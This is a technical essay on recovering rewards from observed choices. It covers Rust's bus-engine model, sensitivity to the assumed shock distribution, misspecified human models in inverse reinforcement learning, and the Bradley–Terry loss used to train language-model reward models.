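Kang's proof that an anchor identifies the rewards requires the anchor's true probability to stay above some positive minimum. The logit model guarantees this when values are bounded, but a sample can still miss an action that has positive probability. Rare anchors also leave little data for temporal-difference methods that solve the anchor equation directly, because these methods use only the records in which the person took the anchor. If she takes it 1% of the time, they can use only about 100 of 10,000 records. The states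 in those records may also differ from the ones she would reach by taking the anchor every time. Kang shows that this mismatch can make the simplest method's estimates grow without limit, even in a two-state example where the true values are zero.

Kang allows a different anchor in each state, so the analyst could choose a common action everywhere if she knew its reward. Zurcher almost always kept low-mileage engines, but Rust wanted to estimate the running costs of keeping them. The cost of replacing an engine was in the company's accounts, but Zurcher almost never replaced one at low mileage.

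The anchor can also be a mix of actions whose average reward the analyst knows, as in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. In the state-value equation, −ln π(a0|s) becomes an average of −ln π over the mix, so a rare action affects the state value less if its weight is small.

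Suppose a mix of 90% keeping and 10% replacing has an average reward of zero at both levels of wear. Changing the constant from 0.5 to 0.01 then changes the reward of keeping a high-wear engine by only 0.04, compared with 3.5 when replacing was the anchor. Most of the uncertainty is now in the reward of replacing a low-wear engine, the action missing from the data. This assumption is harder to justify, because a company can look up the price of an engine but not the average reward of this mix.

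## How much depends on the assumed distribution of the shocks?

The logit formula turns a 70/30 split into a gap of 0.85 because it assumes extreme-value shocks. With two options, only the difference between their shocks matters, and this assumption gives that difference a logistic distribution, which resembles the normal bell curve but has somewhat heavier tails. Economists like the extreme-value assumption mainly because it gives simple formulas. The table compares the logistic gaps with those implied by a normal distribution and by a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. Choices don't reveal the scale of the shocks, so the table scales the three distributions to give the same gap when one option is chosen 75% of the time.

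| Share choosing A | Logistic | Normal | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 3.8 | 35 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.0 | 350 |

If someone chooses A over B 99% of the time, the shocks outweigh A's advantage in value 1% of the time. The inferred gap in value is therefore the size of shock that is exceeded 1% of the time, which depends on the tail of the assumed distribution. More data reduce the sampling error in how often B is chosen, but they don't remove this dependence on the assumed distribution.

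Under all three distributions, A is worth more than B whenever people choose A more than half the time. This is true for any distribution if the two shocks are drawn from it independently, because their difference is then symmetric around zero. It can fail if the shocks' distributions have different shapes. Suppose the bus is worth 0.5 less than driving on average, but its shock is +1 on nine mornings out of ten and −9 on the tenth, when the service breaks down. The commuter takes the bus 90% of the time, so the logit model estimates that the bus is worth 2.2 more than driving.

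### A test with three options

Choices between A and B can't show which distribution is right, because each distribution converts a 90% choice rate into some gap in value. Adding a third option, C, can show this, because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Suppose people choose A over B 90% of the time, and B over C 90% of the time. The gap between A and C is then 4.4 under the logistic distribution, 4.2 under the normal and 6.8 under the Cauchy, so the three models predict that people choose A over C 98.8%, 99.5% and 94.9% of the time, respectively.

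A few hundred comparisons of each pair would usually be enough to tell the Cauchy distribution from the logistic and the normal. Those two are much harder to tell apart. With 1,000 comparisons of each pair, their predictions differ by only about two or three standard errors.

The test also assumes that the shock difference has the same spread for every pair. If the spread were 14% larger for A and C than for the other pairs, the normal model would also predict 98.8%. A failed prediction therefore means that something in the model is wrong, but not necessarily the assumed shape of the distribution.

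### Options that resemble each other

The logit model also assumes that the shocks to different options are independent. As a result, the ratio of two options' probabilities doesn't depend on which other options are available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The standard counterexample involves buses of different colours. Our commuter drives on 60% of mornings, takes a red bus on 30% and cycles on 10%. A second company now starts running blue buses that differ from the red ones only in colour.

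The logit model gives the blue bus the same value as the red one and predicts that she will take each on 23% of mornings, drive on 46% and cycle on 8%. But whatever makes the red bus attractive on a given morning makes the blue one equally attractive, so she will still drive on 60% of mornings and split her bus trips between the two colours. The model also implies that the blue bus makes her 0.26 shock units better off, although it adds nothing.

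The same assumption distorts what an analyst infers from her choices. If she drives on 60% of mornings and takes each bus on 15%, the analyst calculates that a bus is worth ln(60/15) = 1.39 less than driving. Before the blue bus arrived, the same calculation gave 0.69. Her preferences haven't changed, but the analyst now counts the bus as two options.

Nested logit allows for such similarities by putting similar options into groups with correlated shocks, and multinomial probit does so by using normal shocks with any pattern of correlation. The Hotz–Miller inversion works for both, provided the analyst knows the correlations. She can't learn them from choices among one set of options, because she can fit the observed frequencies with any correlations by adjusting the values. She needs to see how choices change when an option appears, disappears or changes in price.

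### Differences between people

Analysts often pool the choices of people with different values. Suppose half of a group values A 4 units more than B, while the other half values them equally. The first half chooses A 98% of the time and the second half 50%, so the overall share is 74%. The logit model converts that share into a value gap of 1.05, although the average gap is 2.

The pooled gap also predicts badly. If B improves by one unit, the share choosing A falls to 61%, because most people in the first half still strongly prefer A. The pooled model predicts a fall to 51%. Differences between people also make the group's choices violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If a bus route closes, its passengers are more likely than the average commuter to switch to another bus, because they tend to be people who like buses.

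In dynamic problems, unobserved differences can look like effects of the state. Suppose half of all new engines have a hidden defect. Each month the manager replaces 10% of the defective engines and 1% of the sound ones, regardless of mileage. He replaces 5.5% of engines in their first month. After a year, most of the defective engines have gone, and he replaces 3.2% of all the remaining engines a month. An analyst who doesn't know about the defect sees the log-odds of keeping an engine rise from 2.8 to 3.4, and may conclude that engines get cheaper to run as they age.

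The Hotz–Miller proposition assumes there are no lasting differences of this kind. When such differences exist, records that follow the same person or machine for long enough can help, because past choices carry information about the hidden type. Norets and Tang (2014), in *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*, credit Kasahara and Shimotsu with showing how to recover each type's choice probabilities and the proportions of the types. The analyst can then apply the inversion to each type separately. A hidden condition that changes over time is harder to handle. Bunting and Ura (2024), in *Faster estimation of dynamic discrete choice models using index invertibility*, allow for one but assume it evolves independently of the observed state and the person's actions.

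### How the assumption reaches future values

When choices affect the future, the distribution also determines the average shock on the chosen action, which is −ln π in the logit model, and therefore the state values and rewards.

The two-state engine problem, in which the manager replaces 10% of low-wear engines and 40% of high-wear ones, shows how large this effect can be. Replacing is again the anchor. The table uses Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails but a finite mean. With the Cauchy distribution, the average shock on the chosen action would be infinite. As before, the scales agree at 75%. The last column gives the predicted shares of low-wear and high-wear engines replaced if replacing earns one extra unit.

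| Shock difference | Reward of keeping, low wear | Reward of keeping, high wear | Replaced after the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.25 | 1.57 | 21%, 59% |
| Logistic | 3.44 | 1.65 | 19%, 59% |
| Student's t | 4.06 | 1.91 | 16%, 59% |

Under all three distributions, the gap in choice-specific value at high wear is about 0.4. The rewards there still range from 1.57 to 1.91, because the discounted advantage of having a low-wear engine next month ranges from 1.16 to 1.52. The assumption used to interpret the 10% choice frequency at low wear therefore changes the reward at high wear, even though the frequencies there hardly depend on the tails.

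The ratio of the two rewards is about 2.1 in every row, so the rows differ mostly in scale. The predictions for high-wear engines are also the same to the nearest percentage point. These comparisons are only partly reassuring, because they cover just three smooth, symmetric distributions and the true one could have any shape.

### Bounds over all nearby distributions

Christensen and Connault (2023), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, propose calculating the range of predictions over all shock distributions within a distance δ of the assumed one, where the analyst chooses δ. The rewards can change too, as long as the model still reproduces the observed choice probabilities. The bounds are the smallest and largest predictions across these combinations of distribution and rewards.

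For any given rewards, searching through all distributions reduces to a convex optimisation problem with a limited number of unknowns, roughly one for each condition the distribution has to meet. A computer solves this problem for one set of rewards after another, looking for the most extreme prediction.

The distance is a statistical divergence, approximately the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probability densities. At δ = 0.01, the distributions are very similar. The analyst sees only choices, but even someone who could see the shocks directly would need about 300 months of them, on average, to get 20-to-1 evidence that they weren't extreme-value.

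In an earlier draft of *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, Christensen and Connault (2021) applied the method to Rust's bus engines and calculated how much the bus company would gain if running costs fell by 10%. With extreme-value shocks, the gain is about 73 shock units per bus, summed over all future months with a discount factor of 0.9999. The bounds on the gain are 44.6 and 105.4 at δ = 0.01, and close to zero and 160.5 at δ = 1.

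The bounds are wide because different distributions imply different costs. Under the extreme-value model, the estimated replacement cost is 10.2 units and the running cost is 2.3. At δ = 0.01, they are 7.3 and 1.4 at the lower bound, and 13.4 and 3.3 at the upper bound. If running costs are low, a 10% cut saves little, and a low replacement cost then explains why Zurcher replaced engines as often as he did.

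Much of this range disappears when we convert it into dollars. At the actual replacement cost of $7,513, a shock unit is worth about $1,020 at the lower bound and $560 at the upper one. The benefit then equals a saving of $4.60 a month per bus at the lower bound and $5.90 at the upper one, compared with $5.40 under extreme-value shocks. A search for the most extreme dollar figure might find other distributions, so these figures aren't bounds on the dollar benefit. At δ = 1, the same conversion gives about $0.70 and $7.00, so larger departures matter even when the analyst knows a price.

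The bounds widen very quickly at first. Christensen and Connault (2023), in the *Supplement to "Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness"*, show that when the distance δ is small, the width of the bounds usually grows with the square root of δ, so making δ a hundred times smaller makes the bounds only ten times narrower. How distance is measured matters less. One alternative measure changed the bus bounds by at most 4%, while a stricter one made them 10% to 30% narrower for δ up to 1.

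Zero counts were a problem here as well. Many mileages had no replacements, so Christensen and Connault used the probabilities from the fitted extreme-value model instead of the raw frequencies. They also dropped the 19 mileage categories in which the fitted probability of replacement was below 0.1%.

The 2021 draft also re-examines a study by Chiappori, Salanié and Weiss, which estimated how much more white American women gained from the marriage market with a college degree than with only some college education. The estimated difference was negative for women born in the early 1940s and positive for those born in the late 1960s. At δ = 0.01, Christensen and Connault could not determine its sign for any cohort.

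When the preference estimates were held fixed and only the distribution of the shocks varied, even very large departures from the assumed distribution produced bounds about as narrow as those at δ = 0.01. Most of the sensitivity therefore came from inferring the preferences. Requiring the shocks to treat different types of husband more symmetrically made the bounds about two-thirds narrower. With this restriction, the data at δ = 0.01 supported the original finding that the difference had risen.

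### When predictions are more stable than rewards

The bus calculation predicts welfare, which depends directly on the size of the rewards. Predictions of behaviour can be less sensitive to the assumed distribution of the shocks. In a first version of *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, Christensen and Connault (2019) simulated a firm that decides each period whether to operate in a market. With extreme-value shocks, a subsidy that cuts the firm's entry cost by 10% raises its chance of entering from 93.6% to 95.0% when demand is high, and from 87.5% to 90.3% when demand is medium.

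If the shocks can follow any distribution that fits the original choices, the lower bound is the original probability whether demand is high or medium, so the subsidy might have practically no effect. The upper bound is 100% when demand is high and lower when it is medium. This simulation has only six states, so the choice probabilities fix the shock distribution at six points. The subsidy's effect depends on how many shocks lie just beyond one of those points, and the data provide little information about that.

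Norets and Tang studied the same question for dynamic choices between two actions. They assume that the shock difference has the same distribution in every state, but they don't assume a particular shape for it. The engine problem gives a simple example of the restrictions they use, which hold for every distribution. The state value rises with the value of keeping at a rate equal to the probability of keeping, which is 60% at high wear and 90% at low wear. The advantage of a low-wear engine must therefore be between 60% and 90% of the difference between the two value gaps, whatever the shape of the distribution. The three distributions in the table all give between 76% and 79%.

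Norets and Tang derive such restrictions for all the states together. A linear program then checks whether proposed rewards, or predicted choice probabilities, satisfy them all.

One test of the method used Rust's bus model, with extreme-value shocks generating the true choice probabilities. If the analyst assumes that running costs rise linearly with mileage but doesn't know the shock distribution, cost parameters five times the true ones still fit those probabilities. Without the linearity assumption, some rewards that fit differ from the true ones by a factor of more than a thousand. Yet at most mileages, the range of predicted choice probabilities after a change in the environment was small compared with the sampling error in a realistic data set. At a few mileages, the assumed distribution still mattered.

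A bus company may therefore be able to work out how many engines to order even if it assumes the wrong distribution, but to estimate what a breakdown costs, it needs either the right distribution or a price from outside the data.

### What survives without the distribution

Some comparisons between rewards don't depend on the shape of the distribution. Suppose a commuter takes the bus equally often in two situations. In one it is 10 minutes slower than driving and $2 cheaper, and in the other it is 25 minutes slower and $5 cheaper. If time and money have constant values, the extra 15 minutes must cancel the extra $3, so a minute is worth 20 cents to her. This calculation only requires that her choice frequency represents the same value gap both times, whatever the size of that gap.

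Bunting and Ura prove a version of this for dynamic choices. If two states lead to the same futures and people choose the same way in both, the gap in immediate reward between the options must also be the same in both. They use the result mainly to save computing time. In simulations of fast-food chains entering local markets, the result provided eight restrictions on eleven reward parameters and made estimation about 21 times faster. The result requires pairs of states with the same futures, which may be hard to find when the state, such as mileage, determines what comes next.

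Paul Ruud showed in 1983 that even a model with the wrong distribution can get such trade-offs right. If the observed characteristics follow a suitable joint distribution, such as the multivariate normal, an analyst who wrongly fits a logit model will get every coefficient wrong by the same factor, so the ratio between the coefficients on time and cost will still be correct. This isn't guaranteed for yes-or-no characteristics, such as whether someone owns a car. The analyst also can't recover the common factor or the constant term from Ruud's result, and so can't use it to predict how many people will choose each option.

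Charles Manski's maximum score estimator, from 1975, does not assume a distribution for the shocks. For two options, it finds the coefficients that most often assign the higher value to the option the person chose. It works if people choose the more valuable option more than half the time in every situation, even if the size of the shocks differs between situations. But it does not distinguish a 51% majority from a 99% majority, so it discards most of the information in the frequencies about how far apart the two values are.

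Maximum score also needs a characteristic, such as cost, that varies continuously over a wide range, and it needs a lot of data. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size instead of the square root, so making an estimate ten times more precise takes about 1,000 times as many observations, compared with 100 times for a logit model.

Other semiparametric estimators assume a formula for the values but not for the shocks, and estimate the curve relating value to choice probability from the data. Roger Klein and Richard Spady published one in 1993 that estimates the curve and the coefficients together. It is more precise than maximum score, but restricts how the shocks can vary with the observed characteristics. The estimated curve is also reliable only over the range of gaps in the data. If no one in the sample chooses A more than 90% of the time, we can't estimate how large a gap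 corresponds to 99%.

These methods cover single choices. In a dynamic problem, the unknown distribution also affects the future values, so the analyst can't write the value gap as a simple formula before estimation. *Semiparametric estimation of dynamic discrete choice models* solves this problem for choices between two actions by deriving an equation that links the size of the shock at each choice probability to the sizes at others. The estimator is easy to compute, but it requires a formula for the rewards and a state variable that varies continuously, such as exact mileage.

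## Does a nearly correct model of human behaviour give a nearly correct reward?

Changing the distribution of the shocks still leaves the person in the model planning well. But real people undervalue the future, hold false beliefs about what their actions lead to, and overlook options. An analyst who ignores such an error attributes its effects to the person's values.

In the two-town problem, a small error in the discount factor β can cause a large error in the recovered reward. Suppose the worker stays 50% of the time when in A and 60% when in B. If the analyst assumes that β is 0.95, the reward of moving from A to B comes out at 3.46. If the worker's β is actually 0.94, the true reward is 2.86, and if it is 0.90, only 1.64. In the engine problem, by contrast, an error of 0.01 in β changes the rewards by only 0.014.

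False beliefs have a similar effect. In the earlier example of the worker whose employer sometimes transfers her, an analyst who overlooked the transfers got 3.46 instead of the true 2.49. If the worker doesn't know about the transfers either, 3.46 is the true reward, and the analyst who allows for them gets it wrong. Better data about the world make this estimate worse because her choices depend on what she believes. Rawat and Rust say structural econometrics aims to infer beliefs and discount factors along with rewards, although choices alone usually can't separate the three.

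### Two theorems with opposite messages

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the model of the person guarantees a small error in the inferred reward. The analyst describes the reward by parameters θ and picks the values that make the recorded choices most likely. They assume that the true behaviour would identify θ, which sets aside the ambiguity from shaping terms. They measure the reward error by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. They measure the model error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the action's true probability to its probability under the model.

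The first theorem shows that a nearly correct model can give a very wrong reward when actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any set of records and any assumed model, there could be a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes in every situation, but for whom the inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. The recorded actions are also this person's most likely ones, meaning those with the highest probability density.

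In an example based on theirs, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. If θ is near 0 she prefers low numbers, and if θ is near 1 she prefers high ones. The analyst sees her pick one number, very close to 1, and infers that θ is near 1. In fact θ is near 0, but she overrates a tiny interval around that number, which makes her a billion times more likely to pick from it than the model implies. If the interval is a trillionth wide, she still picks from it only about once in 1,700 choices, so her behaviour as a whole barely differs from what the model predicts.

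Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial, because it places the quirk exactly where the data happen to be. Their second theorem averages over the data sets that the person might produce:

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · D

Here θ̃ is the inferred parameter vector, θ* is the true one, and D is the divergence at the true reward, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The number c comes from strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of every action's probability to curve downwards as the reward parameters change, with a curvature of at least c everywhere. Roughly, once raising a parameter starts to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again.

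The theorem requires both the person's true behaviour and the assumed model to satisfy the condition. The person with the quirk violates the condition because the probability of the recorded number is very high when θ is near 0 and drops abruptly as θ rises.

The last step of the printed proof is imprecise because it treats choices made under the true reward as if the person had made them under the inferred one. The bound still holds in very large samples, and only the assumed model has to be log-concave. No model can predict choices better on average than the process that produced them. At the true parameters, the assumed model's average log-probability for the person's choices is D below this maximum, so changing the parameters can raise it by at most D. Moving a distance d from the best-fitting parameters lowers it by at least cd²/2, so cd²/2 is at most D, which gives the bound. The quirk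 causes little error in a large sample because only one record in 1,700 would show it.

The size of c matters a great deal. In a logit choice between two options with value gap θ, c is the smallest value of p(1−p) over the gaps the analyst considers. Suppose a commuter takes the bus on 50% of mornings, but the logit model, given her true values, predicts 57%. The divergence is 0.01, and the analyst infers a gap of 0 instead of 0.28. If she takes it on 99% of mornings and the model predicts 96.9%, the divergence is again 0.01, but the analyst infers a gap of 4.60 instead of 3.44. The same divergence therefore produces an error in the inferred gap about four times as large when one option is rarely chosen.

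Ordinary planning can violate the condition. Hong and colleagues give the example of a walker on a three-by-three grid for whom going up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is her best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so the probability that she goes up falls and then rises as θ increases. This can happen whenever an action leaves several options open.

The paper also bounds D for particular biases. For a wrong discount factor, D is at most 2|A|R/((1−β₁)(1−β₂)) times the difference between the assumed factor β₁ and the true factor β₂, where |A| is the number of actions and R is the largest reward. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94, the bound is 13, whereas a model that predicted a coin toss in every situation would have a divergence of at most 0.69. The bound for false beliefs about transitions is also loose, since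 it contains the factor 1/(1−β)². Both bounds shrink to zero as the bias does, but they are not very informative for biases of realistic size.

### Simulated people and ten human pilots

Hong and colleagues therefore tested how fast the error grows in practice. They first simulated people walking across three eight-by-four grids towards a goal worth 3. A closer waypoint was worth 1, squares of lava trapped the walker for no reward, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of an unintended move, which made them too keen on the distant goal. Others had a discount factor below the correct 0.98, which made them settle for the waypoint. The observer assumed correct beliefs and discounting, and tried to infer the goal's value. In all three grids, a small divergence came with a small reward error, and the error grew less than proportionally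 to the divergence.

The second test used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position, between 0 and 1, from 10,000 recorded actions. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines push sideways, and others had not finished learning to fly. The results followed the same pattern as in the grids.

Ten volunteers then played a version with simpler controls. They tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the pooled flights and used it as the true behaviour. The observer's model started as a near-optimal pilot, and as they mixed in more of the imitation program, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate.

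These results are encouraging, but the tests were easy in two respects. Each test had a single unknown number within a known range. The observer considered only goal values between 1 and 4, for example, so the estimate could never be off by more than 2. Each new model of the human pilots also moved straight towards the truth, whereas a real attempt to improve a model might correct one bias and leave another that had been offsetting it.

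### Assuming the wrong kind of bias

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied larger departures by simulating people with eight types of bias, altering the equation that a rational planner solves. Some of the simulated people looked only a few steps ahead, and others overestimated their control over random events. When the observer assumed standard noisy rationality, in which better actions are more likely, its inferences were sometimes worse than keeping its initial beliefs.

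A walker who sees only four steps ahead shows how this can happen. She stops at a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one further away. The observer's model assumes she is noisily rational, and gives her a 5% chance of stopping there if the distant reward is large and an 80% chance if it is small. If he starts with even odds between the two, then after one walk he puts the odds at 16 to 1 that the distant reward is small, and after three walks at about 4,000 to 1. But she would have stopped at the nearby reward in either case, so her behaviour gave no information about the size of the distant one, and each walk made the observer more confident that it was small.

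An approximate model of the bias often helped. In many of the simulations, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. Even an observer who confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a short planning horizon, did better than one who ignored short-sightedness.

A bias can even make behaviour more informative if the observer models it correctly. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers with four possible sets of preferences. An observer who initially thought all four equally likely could gain at most ln 4 = 1.39 units of information. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their preferences, so their behaviour revealed only 0.004 units. Those who planned three steps ahead drove off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so their behaviour revealed 0.70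 units.

### Options the person did not consider

An analyst can also be wrong about what the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught her eye. She didn't notice a cheaper, larger packet on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

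Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes with a robot that learns from a person's routes across a grid containing lava. They measured how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew which routes the person had considered. A negative loss means the mistake happened to help.

| Routes the robot assumed | Did the person consider the best route? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of hers | Yes | 0.04 |
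| All of hers and more | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of hers and some others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of hers and more | No | 0.23 |
| Some of hers and some others | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most mistakes were harmless. The average of 2.06 comes from a few large losses, the largest of which was 24.7. With only 24 simulations per row, the average has a standard error of about 1.3, so it is very uncertain.

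In the worst cases, the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted. Suppose a person knows of only two routes, both bad, and takes the one that crosses slightly less lava. If the robot doesn't know about the other bad route and assumes that she turned down several short, safe ones, her choice looks like the worst available. The robot then concludes that she prefers crossing lava and taking longer routes.

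A mistake of this type can be ordinary. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the square labelled as the goal, while the robot assumed that she had also considered stopping elsewhere. The robot lost 0.67 in reward as a result, where reaching the goal was worth 2. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming that people considered too many options rather than too few. This makes the reversal less likely, but it can still happen, as in the peanut example, where the robot assumed too many.

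### Which errors the standard models tolerate

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which errors in the model of human behaviour leave the inferred reward good enough in every possible case. One standard requires the same behaviour to be best under the inferred reward and the true one. A stricter standard requires both rewards to give the same ranking of all possible decision rules.

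The answer depends on the assumed model. If the analyst assumes that people always act optimally, no error is tolerable by either standard. Much more error is tolerable by the looser standard if the analyst assumes the Boltzmann model, which applies the softmax formula to the values of a perfect planner. The inferred reward then implies the right best behaviour as long as people take every action with some probability and the best action in each situation is the most likely one. The short-sighted walker doesn't meet this condition, because she usually takes the wrong turn. By the stricter standard, the only tolerable error under the Boltzmann model is a wrong noise level. The same is true of the entropy model, which is equivalent to the logit model with shocks.

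With any of these models, a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can lead to a very different reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a similar reward. Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that it would give one. The paper measures the distance between two rewards, which is 0 when they rank all decision rules identically, 1 when the rankings are opposite, and about 0.5 for most unrelated pairs. However small the error in the discount factor, no bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed for the distance between the inferred and true rewards, unless actions have no effect on what happens next.

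The proof uses shaping terms, which don't affect behaviour at the discount factor they were built for. In the engine problem, a shaping term could have Φ = 1,000 for low wear and 0 for high wear. At β = 0.90, this term lowers the immediate reward for replacing an engine by 900 and adds 1,000 to next month's reward for having a low-wear engine. The 1,000 is 900 after discounting, so the two changes cancel and the manager's behaviour stays the same. At β = 0.91, the discounted benefit is 910, so replacing gains 10 units and he would replace more than 99% of engines at any wear. His choices at 0.90 can't show whether his true reward contains this term. An analyst who assumes 0.91 must therefore infer the same reward with or without the term, even though the two true rewards lead to entirely different behaviour under her model.

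Wrong transition probabilities cause the same problem, and Skalse and Abate illustrate it with a slippery grid. Suppose a walker who tries to go right moves straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for any rightward move. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move. Both give 1 on average, so they lead to the same behaviour. On a grid that isn't slippery, the first favours going right and the second discourages it.

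### Why the two readings differ

Hong and colleagues see a "reason for hope", because improving models of people should improve estimates of what they want. Skalse and Abate see "a serious challenge" to learning people's preferences from behaviour, because they expect every model of human behaviour to be somewhat wrong and find that even mild errors can make the inferred reward useless. The theorems don't contradict each other, because the two groups measure errors differently and allow for different possible rewards.

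Suppose a commuter takes the bus on 51% of mornings, although the assumed model would predict 49% from her true values. The analyst infers that she prefers the bus by 0.04 shock units, when she actually prefers driving by 0.04. Hong and colleagues' measure gives a squared error of 0.006, but Skalse and Abate's gives a distance of 1, the largest possible, because the ranking is reversed. A machine that maximised the inferred reward would always choose the bus. The commuter would lose only 0.04 shock units a day, though this is the full difference in value between her two options.

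Skalse and Abate object that two rewards can be close in Hong and colleagues' sense and still lead to opposite behaviour. They also object to assuming a unique best-fitting reward, and to relying on log-concavity without showing that it usually holds. Hong and colleagues concede much of this. They measure errors in the reward's parameters because no bound on performance is possible when the machine may later act in an unknown environment, where small errors in the reward can have large effects.

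The pessimistic results are about the worst case, so a single strange reward is enough to rule out a guarantee. One example is the reward of the manager with the shaping term, who gains and loses hundreds of units that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate accept that excluding such rewards could restore some guarantees, as long as the true reward isn't one of them. An anchor action is one way to exclude them, which is why a small error in β barely changed the rewards in the engine problem. An analyst with this kind of outside knowledge can reasonably expect a small bias to leave the reward nearly correct, but without that knowledge, a good fit to behaviour gives no assurance about the reward.

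### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

Learning the reward and the bias together from the same behaviour doesn't avoid the problem. A person who pursues a goal perfectly acts exactly like one who has the opposite goal and always makes the worst choice for it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out such degenerate solutions.

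*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) repeats the warning that inference is brittle when the behavioural model is wrong. It proposes training a system on tasks where the reward is known, so that the system learns directly how behaviour relates to reward. This helps only if people show similar biases in the training tasks and the new ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption, common to most earlier methods, that a person's behaviour stays fixed while someone observes it.

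*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more positive guarantee. If some reward close to the true one explains the person's behaviour in every environment, the learned reward works about as well in new environments as the person's own behaviour does, apart from the usual estimation error. The guarantee covers someone who is slightly mistaken about the goal or a little noisier than the analyst assumes.

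A short-sighted person may not meet this condition. Suppose the engine manager thinks only of the current month, but the analyst assumes β = 0.9. She can explain his present behaviour perfectly with rewards of 3.44 and 1.65 for keeping low-wear and high-wear engines, instead of the true 2.20 and 0.41. If sturdier engines arrive, she will predict from her rewards that he will replace 7% of low-wear engines and 54% of high-wear ones. But he will keep replacing 10% and 40%, because he ignores the future benefit of a sturdier engine.

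## What does a reward model recover from sparse comparisons?

To train a reward model, developers show annotators a user's prompt to a language model and two responses, and ask which response is better. This is a choice between two options with no later periods, so the Hotz–Miller inversion takes its simplest form. But most pairs of responses have a label from only one annotator, whereas Harold Zurcher's records contained thousands of decisions about similar engines.

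### The Bradley–Terry loss

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt x and a response y into one number, the score r(x,y). The Bradley–Terry model, which is the logit model for two options, gives the probability P that an annotator prefers response A to response B:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d = r(x,A) − r(x,B)

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded labels as likely as possible. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the standard loss as the negative logarithm of each label's probability. The loss is ln(1 + exp(−d)) if the annotator chose A and ln(1 + exp(d)) if she chose B.

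Suppose a share p of annotators prefers A. The average loss on this pair is then

p ln(1 + exp(−d)) + (1 − p) ln(1 + exp(d))

The slope of the loss with respect to d is P − p, the predicted share minus the true share. The loss is lowest where the two shares are equal, at d = ln(p/(1−p)). If 70% of annotators prefer A, the gap d is 0.85, as in the logit inversion.

The loss depends only on the gap d, and annotators don't compare responses to different prompts. If a poem scores 3 and an answer to a tax question scores 2, the labels give no reason to think the poem is better.

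### One label per pair

The derivation assumes that the share p is known, but a single label gives a frequency of either 0 or 1. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the usual assumption that each label is one random draw from a population where a share p prefers A. According to *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), developers may have only one such draw for each pair when human annotation is expensive.

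The network therefore has to pool information across prompts. Suppose 1,000 pairs differ mainly in that one response starts with a direct answer, and annotators choose that response in 700 of them. The network can estimate that a direct answer is worth 0.85, with a standard error of 0.07, although no pair has more than one label. This is like smoothing over similar mileages in the bus data, and it has the same weakness. If a direct answer is worth nothing for half of the prompts and 2.2 for the other half, annotators also choose it 70% of the time. A network that does not distinguish the two kinds of prompt estimates 0.85 for all of them.

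One label per pair also doesn't show whether people disagree about each pair or the pairs themselves differ. People might split 70 to 30 on every pair in favor of the response that starts with a direct answer, or they might all agree on every pair and prefer that response in 70% of them. The network can't distinguish these cases unless it finds another feature that predicts the exceptions. A second label per pair would distinguish them, because two annotators would agree on 58% of pairs in the first case and on all of them in the second.

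Developers still have a good reason to label each pair only once. For estimating an average preference, 10,000 labels on different pairs are at least as informative as five labels on each of 2,000 pairs.

### Preferences that no scores fit

Some patterns of preference don't correspond to any set of scores, such as when 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that minimising the loss still gives the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and weight each pair by how often it occurs in the data.

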